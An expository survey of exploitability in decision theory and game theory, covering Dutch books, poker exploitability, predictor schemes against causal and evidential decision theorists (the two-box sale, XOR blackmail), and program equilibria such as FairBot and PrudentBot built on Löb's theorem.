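| Outcome | No sucker's payoff in any round | At least the security level of 8 | Never behind | Fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(12, 12)**, full cooperation | passes | passes | passes | passes |
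| **(9, 14)**, the skewed bargain | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| **(10, 11)**, the costly compromise | fails, 0.2 rounds on average | passes | fails | passes |
| **(8, 8)**, no cooperation | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Strictly, the definitions apply to agents or strategies, not to outcomes. One failure is enough to show that an agent is exploitable, but passing one test shows little, because a different rival might do better against her.

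The rule needs the part about failed bargaining to cover cases where both players get less than the fair payoff. When tit-for-tat gets 6 against a permanent defector's 11, both are below the fair 12, so the first part of the rule doesn't count this as exploitation. The part about failed bargaining does, because the players never reached a bargain and the defector ends up above the equilibrium payoff of 8 while tit-for-tat ends up below it. This part has to be limited to cases where bargaining fails, because otherwise an agent could excuse accepting 9 against 14 on the ground that 9 is more than 8.

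The rule needs no common scale, because it compares each player's payoff with that player's own payoff at N. If the rival's numbers double, so does the rival's fair payoff. The difficulty lies instead in defining N, which Yudkowsky calls "magical", since utilities have no natural common unit in which to split a gain evenly. The rule also does little to limit what the agent gives up in a compromise. She may lose more than the rival does, as at (10, 11), as long as the rival also loses something.

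### Sure losses and distance from equilibrium

Philosophers who write about exploitation often mean exploitation through bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent who has a betting quotient for each claim, the price at which she will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Suppose her quotients for rain and for no rain are both 0.6. A bookmaker sells her both bets, each of which pays $1 if it wins. She pays $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent is unexploitable in this sense if nobody can make one against her.

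Two theorems establish when this is possible. The first is that if an agent's quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a loss. The second is that no such set exists if the quotients obey the axioms, at least when the number of bets is finite. The bookmaker in the example doesn't need to know anything about the weather, because the guaranteed loss depends only on how the agent's prices relate to each other.

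An agent with consistent betting prices can still lose money on average to someone who knows more, because consistency only rules out Dutch books, which guarantee a loss, and not bets that lose, say, three times in four. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a bet with a predictor that CDT agents accept at an expected loss, but they need a further step to make the loss certain. They note that a Dutch book is arguably more convincing, because proponents of CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate expectations.

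Poker researchers measure exploitability as a quantity. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, and each player has a value v, which is what she expects if both play optimally. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the traditional definition for a strategy s:

exploitability(s) = v − min U(s, t), over all strategies t of the opponent

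The exploitability of a strategy s is the gap between the security level v, which is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee, and the expected payoff that s guarantees. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is zero exactly when s is an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Several definitions of exploitation agree in games like this. For example, v is 0 in a symmetric zero-sum game, so a player who guarantees v also never falls behind the opponent on average.

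A strategy that is safe in this sense can win less than one that exploits a predictable opponent. *Decision Theories*, a series of online posts about a tournament between programs, gives the example of an opponent who always plays Rock. The equilibrium strategy only breaks even against this opponent, and *Decision Theories* recommends playing Paper instead. But always playing Paper has an exploitability of 1, just as always playing Rock does. A player can compromise by choosing Paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. She then wins an average of ¼ per round if the opponent keeps playing Rock, and loses ¼ if the opponent switches to Scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies how to model and exploit opponents in poker, makes the same point about best responses in general, which earn the most if the model of the opponent is right but can be highly exploitable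 if it is wrong.

Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium play and guaranteed payoffs come apart, as *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) points out. Tennenholtz discusses an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann, with Row's payoffs first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move half the time and have an expected payoff of 3. If Column switches to always playing Right, Column's expected payoff stays at 3, but Row's drops to 2. Row could have guaranteed an expected payoff of 3 by playing Top three quarters of the time. *Decision Theories* says that a program playing a Nash equilibrium can be sure that its opponent will not exploit it. This is right if exploitation requires the exploiter to gain, since by definition no player gains by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium. But the opponent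 may still be able to lower the program's payoff without gaining, as Column does to Row here.

Ganzfried extends exploitability to games with more players by taking the most that any player could gain by changing only her own strategy. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 2, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, and mutual defection gets a perfect score of 0. The score is useful for judging how close an algorithm has come to an equilibrium, but it is a misleading test of whether any player has taken advantage of another.

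### Permanent defection passes

An agent who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma does well by nearly all these standards. She never gets the sucker's payoff and always gets at least her security level. If her rival cooperates in k of the four rounds, she gets 8 + 3k and the rival gets 8 − 2k, so she never falls behind. She also satisfies both parts of the fairness rule, because the rival never reaches 12 and she never drops below 8. Two agents who always defect are also in equilibrium. Dutch books are similarly easy to avoid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet.

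Unexploitability alone is therefore cheap, at least in this game. What it costs is the gain from cooperation. (In poker it is not cheap even to compute. For a game with a six-card deck, *StratFormer* ran an equilibrium-finding algorithm for a million iterations to bring exploitability below one in a million.)

An unexploitable plan need not cooperate, so researchers who want cooperation have to require it separately. One of Akin's conditions for a "good" plan in the repeated game is that whenever a rival averages at least R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, both players average exactly R. With R as the fair point, this is close to the first part of Yudkowsky's rule. But permanent defection meets the condition trivially, because no rival averages as much as R against it. Akin therefore also requires a good plan to keep cooperating after both players have cooperated.

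Strategies that both resist exploitation and sustain cooperation with their own kind can be rare. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) examined all 65,536 deterministic strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that look back two rounds, when players occasionally make the wrong move by accident. They found 2,144 strategies that never let an opponent get ahead in the long run, including permanent defection, and 7,639 that keep cooperating with their own kind despite the accidents. Only eight did both, whereas about 250 would if the two properties were independent. The properties conflict because an agent has to forgive accidental defections to keep cooperation going and punish deliberate ones to avoid exploitation, but it cannot tell them apart. Without accidents the conflict disappears, and even tit-for-tat has both properties.

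### Missing a gain

Two agents who always defect both miss the gain from cooperating, but neither exploits the other. The size of an agent's shortfall doesn't determine whether a rival has exploited her. Suppose the fair outcome gives each agent 12. At (8, 8), she and her rival both get 4 less than that. At (9, 14), she gets only 3 less, but her rival gets 2 more.

An agent can also miss a gain by cooperating when it could defect without being punished. FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues complain that it "wastes utility" by cooperating even with a program that always cooperates. This may be a fault, but it is not exploitability by their definition, since both programs cooperate. Equilibrium strategies in poker have a similar weakness. They guarantee the value of the game against any opponent but may fail to profit from even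 a very bad opponent's mistakes, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains.

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on the same distinction when they argue against CDT. They note that no decision theory can earn the most in every situation, because somebody could always set up a problem that rewards agents simply for using a different one. A CDT agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem misses out on a million dollars, but she does not hand over any money, and she may reasonably reply that she will never face such a problem. That reply is weaker if she would voluntarily lose money to another agent when she could have walked away, because the other agent then has a reason to put her in that situation.

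## How a predictor can profit from causal and evidential reasoners

CDT agents are safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they always defect, but in some other games a rival who predicts them can push them below their security level. Oesterheld and Conitzer exploit CDT agents by offering two boxes for sale. EDT agents decline the offer, but a predictor can get money out of them with a carefully worded letter.

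### The two-box sale

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both contain money if she expected him to buy neither. She is right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all of this, and he has no random device whose result she cannot predict.

Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if she was wrong about him, which has a probability of 25%. Her expected profit is therefore

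$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

and his expected loss is the same. An EDT buyer takes this into account. Given that he buys a box, its contents are worth 75 cents on average, which is less than the price, so he buys neither.

A CDT buyer cannot change what is in a box by buying it. He therefore values each box by how likely it seemed to contain money before he took his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted the first box and the second, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1,

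(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. So at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing $3, which makes it worth $1.50 or more to him. Suppose he thinks that she predicted the first box with probability 40%, the second with 50% and neither with 10%. The first box is then worth 0.6 × $3 = $1.80, and he expects to gain 80 cents by buying it. Whatever he believes about her prediction, CDT tells him to buy something.

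Once he has paid, the buyer shares the seller's expectations, because his purchase is evidence about her prediction. He now values the box he bought at 75 cents and the one he left at $2.25 or more. He could have foreseen this regret before buying. Declining would have guaranteed him $0, so his expected payoff of −$0.25 is below his security level, and the seller gains what he loses.

### A fee for staying out of the sale

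Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the sale to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

On Monday, the CDT buyer forecasts his own choice on Tuesday as he would forecast anyone else's. He knows that he will buy a box and that whichever one he buys has a 75% chance of being empty. He expects to lose an average of $0.25 if the sale goes ahead, so he pays $0.20 to cancel it. That $0.20 is a certain loss, which he could have avoided by refusing both offers. The seller does not need perfect foresight, or even to know more than the buyer, since someone else can make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to her unopened.

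The problem is what he will do on Tuesday. A buyer who reasoned by EDT on Monday but knew he would reason by CDT on Tuesday would pay the fee too.

### Replies in defence of CDT

Defenders of CDT already accept that its advice can change over time. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterwards, when the agent can no longer affect it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the buyer's case is different because he cannot affect the prediction on either Monday or Tuesday. He views the choice differently on Tuesday only because he is then making it.

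One repair is for the buyer to follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He then never pays the fee, because refusing both offers always leaves him 20 cents better off than paying it. But the original sale involves only one choice, so he still buys a box. It is also unclear when the policy should start. If it starts before the first decision, then a trivial choice the day before the predictor examines him, about whether to eat a peppermint, would make him take one box in Newcomb's problem.

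The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which weakens a different defence, that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough to run the sale. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, $2.10 makes one box look worth at least $1.05, while the box he buys contains less than 95 cents on average. Most people are somewhat predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows, she can predict it perfectly, however it reasons.

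A buyer who picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking whichever box looks better, so he may break ties alphabetically and keep losing. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. The CDT agent then prefers not to toss, which puts him back in the original sale.

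Neal argues that people who reason by CDT in such cases randomise whether they mean to or not. Neal's example is "Newcomb insurance", in which an agent takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Neal imagines that the agent has a button that switches her provisional choice, and that a timer makes the choice final at some unknown moment in the last ten minutes. Whichever choice she is about to make, the other starts to look better, so she keeps pressing the button, and her final choice depends on stray thoughts and fidgeting. A predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail to be right even 80% of the time. Forbidding randomisation would therefore amount to forbidding CDT. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the two-box sale. Even if it does, it concerns human reasoners and would not protect a program whose source code is known.

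Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects to the version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, in which the buyer relies on the beliefs he held before deliberating. Schwarz thinks that an option must still look best at the moment of choosing. The buyer then cannot rationally take either box, because deciding on one makes the other look better. He cannot rationally decline either, because deciding to decline suggests that both boxes are full. So he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an EDT buyer and has no reason to pay the fee. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, but can also understand the view that rationality does not settle the matter.

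Another option is to make the buyer averse to risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) studies a related problem with an envelope that holds $40 and two boxes that hold $100 between them. A predictor has put all $100 in the box it expects the agent not to take, or $50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more. Solomon applies a version of CDT that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by replacing a probability p with p². Under the p² rule, an agent who thinks the predictor expected her to take the envelope with probability ½, and each box with probability ¼, values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope.

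The same rule can lead a buyer to decline the two-box sale. If he is certain that the seller predicted a purchase, and thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box, each box is worth ¼ × $3 = $0.75 to him, so he declines. But his refusal depends on those beliefs. Suppose he becomes 75% confident that she expected him to buy nothing, and divides the remaining 25% equally between the boxes. Each box is then worth about $2.30 to him, so he buys. Solomon accepts that an agent who is confident enough that the predictor expected him to buy nothing will always prefer a box.

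Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a larger change, in which the buyer holds a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them. He then buys neither box, since either may well be empty, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This resembles playing for one's security level, and it abandons the single set of probabilities that the CDT formula relies on.

### The letter that EDT agents pay for

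The CDT buyer loses money because he ignores what his choice reveals about the boxes. EDT agents can lose money by paying attention to such evidence. In a problem called XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

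- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor explains this rule in the letter. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.) The predictor makes no threat and has no effect on the termites. We assume for now that it is never wrong.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given that she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, whereas given that she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000.

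Now compare the two policies before anyone knows whether the letter will come. Let t be the probability of termites.

| Policy | When the letter arrives | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | If there are no termites (probability 1 − t) | $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) |
| **Refuse** | If there are termites (probability t) | $1,000,000t |

If t is 1%, an agent who pays loses $10,990 on average, and one who refuses loses $10,000. The payer gets the letter 99% of the time, and the refuser gets it 1% of the time. Both have the same risk of termites, so the payer's extra $990 only enriches the predictor. An EDT agent compares people who receive the letter, among whom payers lose far less than refusers. This comparison is misleading because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested.

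The predictor does not have to be very accurate. If t is 1% and the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, an EDT agent pays as long as the predictor is right just over 51% of the time.

The repair that allows some EDT agents to smoke in the smoking lesion problem does not help here. Even an EDT agent who knows herself perfectly, and knows she is about to pay, believes that refusing would mean she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she refuses only if she assigns paying a probability of zero, which leaves her unable to evaluate it.

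*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) contains an earlier version of the problem, in which an AI trades on the stock market. The AI assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher known for honesty can read its source code. Since there is no scandal 99.6% of the time, the researcher can nearly always collect payment from the AI.

An EDT agent would also pay a fee like the one in the extended two-box sale. If t is 1%, then before any letter arrives she expects to lose $990 to the predictor, so she would pay $500 to cancel the scheme. She could have kept the $500 by refusing the offer and ignoring any letter. Unlike the CDT buyer, she can point to an event that changes her perspective, because her response becomes evidence about the termites only once the letter has arrived.

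A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying has no effect on the termites.

### The predictor's skill and the victim's theory

The seller's predictive skill is not enough by itself to make anyone lose money in the sale. The table shows what the buyer does and his expected earnings when the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time and when she guesses, putting $3 in one of the two boxes at random.

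| | CDT buyer | EDT buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller right 50% of the time** | buys, gains $0.50 | buys, gains $0.50 |
| **Seller right 75% of the time** | buys, loses $0.25 | declines, breaks even |

With $3 at stake, the seller breaks even on average if she predicts correctly two thirds of the time. If she is more accurate than that, no buyer can expect to profit, but only those whose decision theory recommends buying anyway lose money on average.

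The seller can profit even if she uses the same decision theory as the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that she may follow either CDT or EDT. Nobody is predicting her, so she would act the same way under either theory.

The sale cannot lower CDT's universalised performance, because when CDT agents play each other, one gains what the other loses. Suppose the meta-game's pool contains only this sale, and the seller always has 75% accuracy. Then V(CDT, CDT) is 0, and V(EDT, EDT) is also 0 because EDT agents make no sale. But when a CDT agent plays an EDT agent, with roles assigned at random, the CDT agent loses 25 cents as the buyer and earns nothing as the seller. It loses 12.5 cents on average, which the EDT agent gains, so CDT is exploitable by EDT in this game. If the pool contains only XOR blackmail, EDT is exploitable by CDT instead, because a CDT agent in the predictor's role can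 collect from an EDT homeowner, but an EDT agent in that role cannot collect from a CDT homeowner.

### Whether FDT's safety is well defined

FDT agents avoid both losses, at least when the predictor works by modelling their decision procedure. An FDT buyer reasons that if his procedure had produced a different output, the seller would probably have made a different prediction. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 on average by buying a box, so he declines. The FDT homeowner reasons that a different output would have changed whether she received the letter, but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay.

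The FDT agent makes the same choice as a CDT agent but disagrees about what would have happened if she had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and refused to pay, which means that she has termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, in which case a predictor that never errs would have erred. The FDT agent thinks that if she were someone who pays, the letter would not have come.

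UDT agents compare policies, so they get the same results from the calculations above. A UDT buyer with an unpredictable coin would toss it, because that policy earns 50 cents on average.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises FDT for relying on logically impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

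It is also unclear what else should change when we suppose that FDT has a different output for one problem. Schwarz asks whether we may hold its outputs for all other problems fixed. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. Schwarz wonders why the agent should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is not an impossible supposition because such agents could exist.

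MacAskill concludes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that without an account of these suppositions, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new theory. He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would show none, and none whenever ours would show one. The two calculators compute different things if the minus sign marks negative numbers in both countries, but the same thing in different notation if it marks positive numbers abroad. MacAskill thinks it is likewise a matter of interpretation whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

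*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes part of FDT more precise by representing CDT, EDT and FDT as different operations on causal diagrams with extra variables for mechanisms. Given such a diagram, one can calculate what FDT recommends, but someone still has to decide which arrows belong in it.

This decides whether an FDT agent loses money in the two-box sale. Suppose the seller knows only that people from the buyer's town usually choose the left box. Like the Newcomb predictor who goes by eye colour, she neither runs nor models the buyer's decision procedure, so on what MacAskill considers the most natural reading of FDT, her prediction does not depend on that procedure's output. The FDT buyer then reasons exactly as a CDT buyer does, values one of the boxes at $1.50 or more, and buys it at an expected loss. An EDT buyer who knows how accurate the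 seller's predictions are declines to buy, no matter how she makes them.

An FDT agent could avoid this by supposing that a different output would also have changed what other people from his town chose in the past. Neal considers a supposition of this kind for Newcomb's problem and calls it "rather extravagant". Oesterheld and Conitzer count FDT among the theories that decline the offer, but this seems right only if the seller models the buyer or FDT makes some such supposition. (FDT's answer to XOR blackmail is more secure. If the agent treats the prediction as independent of her output, she reasons as a CDT agent does and still refuses.)

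Until someone specifies what depends on the output of a decision procedure, nobody can determine which sellers an FDT agent is safe from. This objection does not rest on intuitions about what is rational, although *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over FDT as an impasse between people with opposing intuitions.

### Newcomb-like questions for language models

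To use either scheme, a predictor has to know something about how its target makes decisions. If the target is a language model, the predictor can ask it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some are about attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Others test capability, such as whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask.

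The study measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to these questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. The measure does not show which decision theory the models follow, since two models that would both defect against a copy agree just as much as two that would both cooperate. But similarity may be all the seller needs in the two-box sale. If she has a model that picks the same box as the buyer 55% of the time, she can profit by using its choices as her predictions.

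## Programs that read each other's code and cannot be exploited

In a program game, both players can predict each other, unlike in the two-box sale, where only the seller could predict the other party. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses that player's move. The program takes the place of a decision theory, so submitting one is a move in a meta-game.

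Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently found a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It gets 3 against a copy of itself and at least 2 against any other program. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, calls it CliqueBot and reports that Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that two CliqueBots are in Nash equilibrium, and named this kind of equilibrium a program equilibrium. If Column submits CliqueBot, Row gets 3 by submitting it too, and at most 2 by submitting any other program, because Column's program then defects.

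Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs such programs can sustain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes them as all the payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently (at random, if they like) and that give each player at least her security level, the minimum the others could hold her to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 2. For example, Row's program could cooperate 80% of the time and Column's all the time, with each set to defect if the other player submits anything else. Row then averages 3.4 and Column 2.4. Column accepts this because she would get at most 2 by submitting a different program, so reading code can protect a player's security level without giving her an equal share.

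CliqueBot's weakness is that it gets a payoff of only 2 against almost every other program. Even two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code. Their programmers could add a list of acceptable programs, but then they would have to anticipate what programs the others will write.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one. Its choice depends only on what the opponent's code does, not on how the code is written. The proof has to be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can be used to prove things about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

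Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This is not obvious, because each seems to need the other to commit first. Critch (2016) asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this case and reports, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, that all of them got it wrong at first.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that whenever Peano Arithmetic can prove the statement "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it can also prove φ itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, but only that they are reliable for statements it can prove anyway.

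Now let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so φ is true.
2. This follows from FairBot's code alone, so Peano Arithmetic can prove that if φ has a proof, φ is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove φ.
4. Both FairBots find a proof of φ and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues give a second version of the argument that does not assume the two programs are identical. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. This means that FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate, as can some that use different axioms.

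PrudentBot is a stricter program that also takes advantage of CooperateBot, which always cooperates. It cooperates with an opponent only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet both. With the standard payoffs, the program on the left earns:

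| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. If it checked only the opponent's move against itself, it could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because it can prove that both will cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove a general version of this for programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about behaviour. If such a program considers only its opponent's move against itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

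The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof fails. Showing that the search fails requires ruling out a proof in Peano Arithmetic of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". This depends on Peano Arithmetic being consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove but PA+1 includes as an axiom.

### What the guarantee rests on

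FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate. If the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so neither program ever gets the sucker's payoff, whatever the opponent's decision theory, motives or intelligence.

FairBot is safe from exploitation only if its opponent runs the code it shows. A rival that shows FairBot's code but runs DefectBot's gets 5 and leaves FairBot with 0. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most obviously artificial part of their setup. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that have less information. One of their programs receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each. It cooperates if the programs that it can prove would cooperate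 with it have a high enough total probability. It can still get the sucker's payoff, because its actual opponent may not be one of those programs.

Transparency is provably useless if every player can replace her program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. The only pure equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program without reading it may not rule out such a replacement, since the program may cooperate on the test inputs and defect on others.

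Limited computing power can stop FairBot from cooperating, but it doesn't make FairBot exploitable. Critch's version checks all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate. If k is too small, two copies defect against each other, but FairBot never cooperates with a defector, whatever the value of k.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The result also covers other pairs of programs, even if their limits differ, as long as a proof that the opponent will cooperate is enough to make each program cooperate. The programs must also allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Nobody knows how large k has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and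 suggests starting with the smallest sufficient k for two simple programs.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt, because its second condition requires a proof that another program's search fails. A limited search covers finitely many proofs, so one can always prove that it fails by checking them all, but the resulting proof may be far longer than any of them. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to the open question of whether a proof system can show in about k characters that it contains no contradiction of that length.

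It also matters what a program does when it finds no proof. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), in *49*, Oesterheld points out that the argument for FairBot also works with the two moves swapped. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot.

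Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when this program meets FairBot and both have the same proof limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect, and the other program, which sounds more generous, cooperates and gets 0. They checked this result in the proof-checking language Lean, along with limited FairBot's safety and its cooperation with its copy.

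### How a rival can mislead a naive prover

*Decision Theories* asks what program to enter in a tournament of many different games, which the entrants do not know in advance. In each round, two programs see each other's code and the code of the game, and they remember nothing from earlier rounds. A program may meet rivals written to win, copies of itself (whose winnings its author does not receive) and special cases such as an unconditional cooperator or a Newcomb predictor. The aim is a program that would be safe even if its source code were public, just as an equilibrium strategy is safe to announce. This is demanding because rivals who had read the code could write programs specifically to exploit it.

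An obvious design is a program that tries to prove, for each possible move, a statement of the form "if I make this move, my payoff will be u". If it finds a proof for every move, it makes the move with the highest proven payoff. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium strategy. This program would seem to get at least its equilibrium payoff.

But in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the program gets $1 for choosing a and $10 for choosing b. It could reason as follows:

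1. It proves that it will choose a.
2. It proves that if it chooses a, it gets $1.
3. It proves that if it chooses b, it gets $0. This is true because it will not choose b.
4. It chooses a, because $1 is more than $0.

Every statement in this chain is true, because the choice in step 4 confirms what step 1 proved. The statement in step 3 is called a spurious counterfactual. Schwarz's objection to FDT concerned the same kind of supposition. Here, rivals can use spurious counterfactuals to exploit the program.

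Slepnev showed how a rival could exploit a naive prover. The rival writes a program that searches all proofs for a proof of a particular spurious counterfactual, such as "if the other program does anything but a, it loses $1,000", and stops only when it finds one. The rival designs the program so that if such a proof exists, the naive prover relies on the counterfactual and chooses a. The counterfactual is then true, since the naive prover does nothing but a. So if the counterfactual has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, it does have a proof, and the naive prover chooses a.

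*Decision Theories* does not find a way to exploit a naive prover like this in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the program is given the payoffs and only has to prove how the opponent will respond to each move. Even then, spurious counterfactuals could make it defect against its own copy. A reader's comment mentions a possible repair, in which the program immediately makes any move it can prove it will not make. Making the move would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound proof system can never produce such a proof, and the chain above cannot start.

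FairBot avoids the problem because it searches only for a proof of what its opponent will actually do, without evaluating what would follow from a move it does not make.

Orthonormal, who wrote *Decision Theories* under that pseudonym, later proposed a program called Masquerade. It works out how much DefectBot and FairBot would each earn if they played in its place, and picks whichever of these "masks" would earn more. If that mask would earn more than the payoff for mutual defection, Masquerade looks for a proof that the opponent will treat it as it would treat the mask. If it finds one, it makes the mask's move. Otherwise it defects.

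Against FairBot, the DefectBot mask earns 2 and the FairBot mask earns 3, so Masquerade cooperates. Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask earns 5, so Masquerade defects. orthonormal wants the program to be unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can profit by forcing its payoff below that of its default equilibrium. This condition closely resembles the part of Yudkowsky's fairness rule that covers failed bargaining.

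### Running the opponent's program

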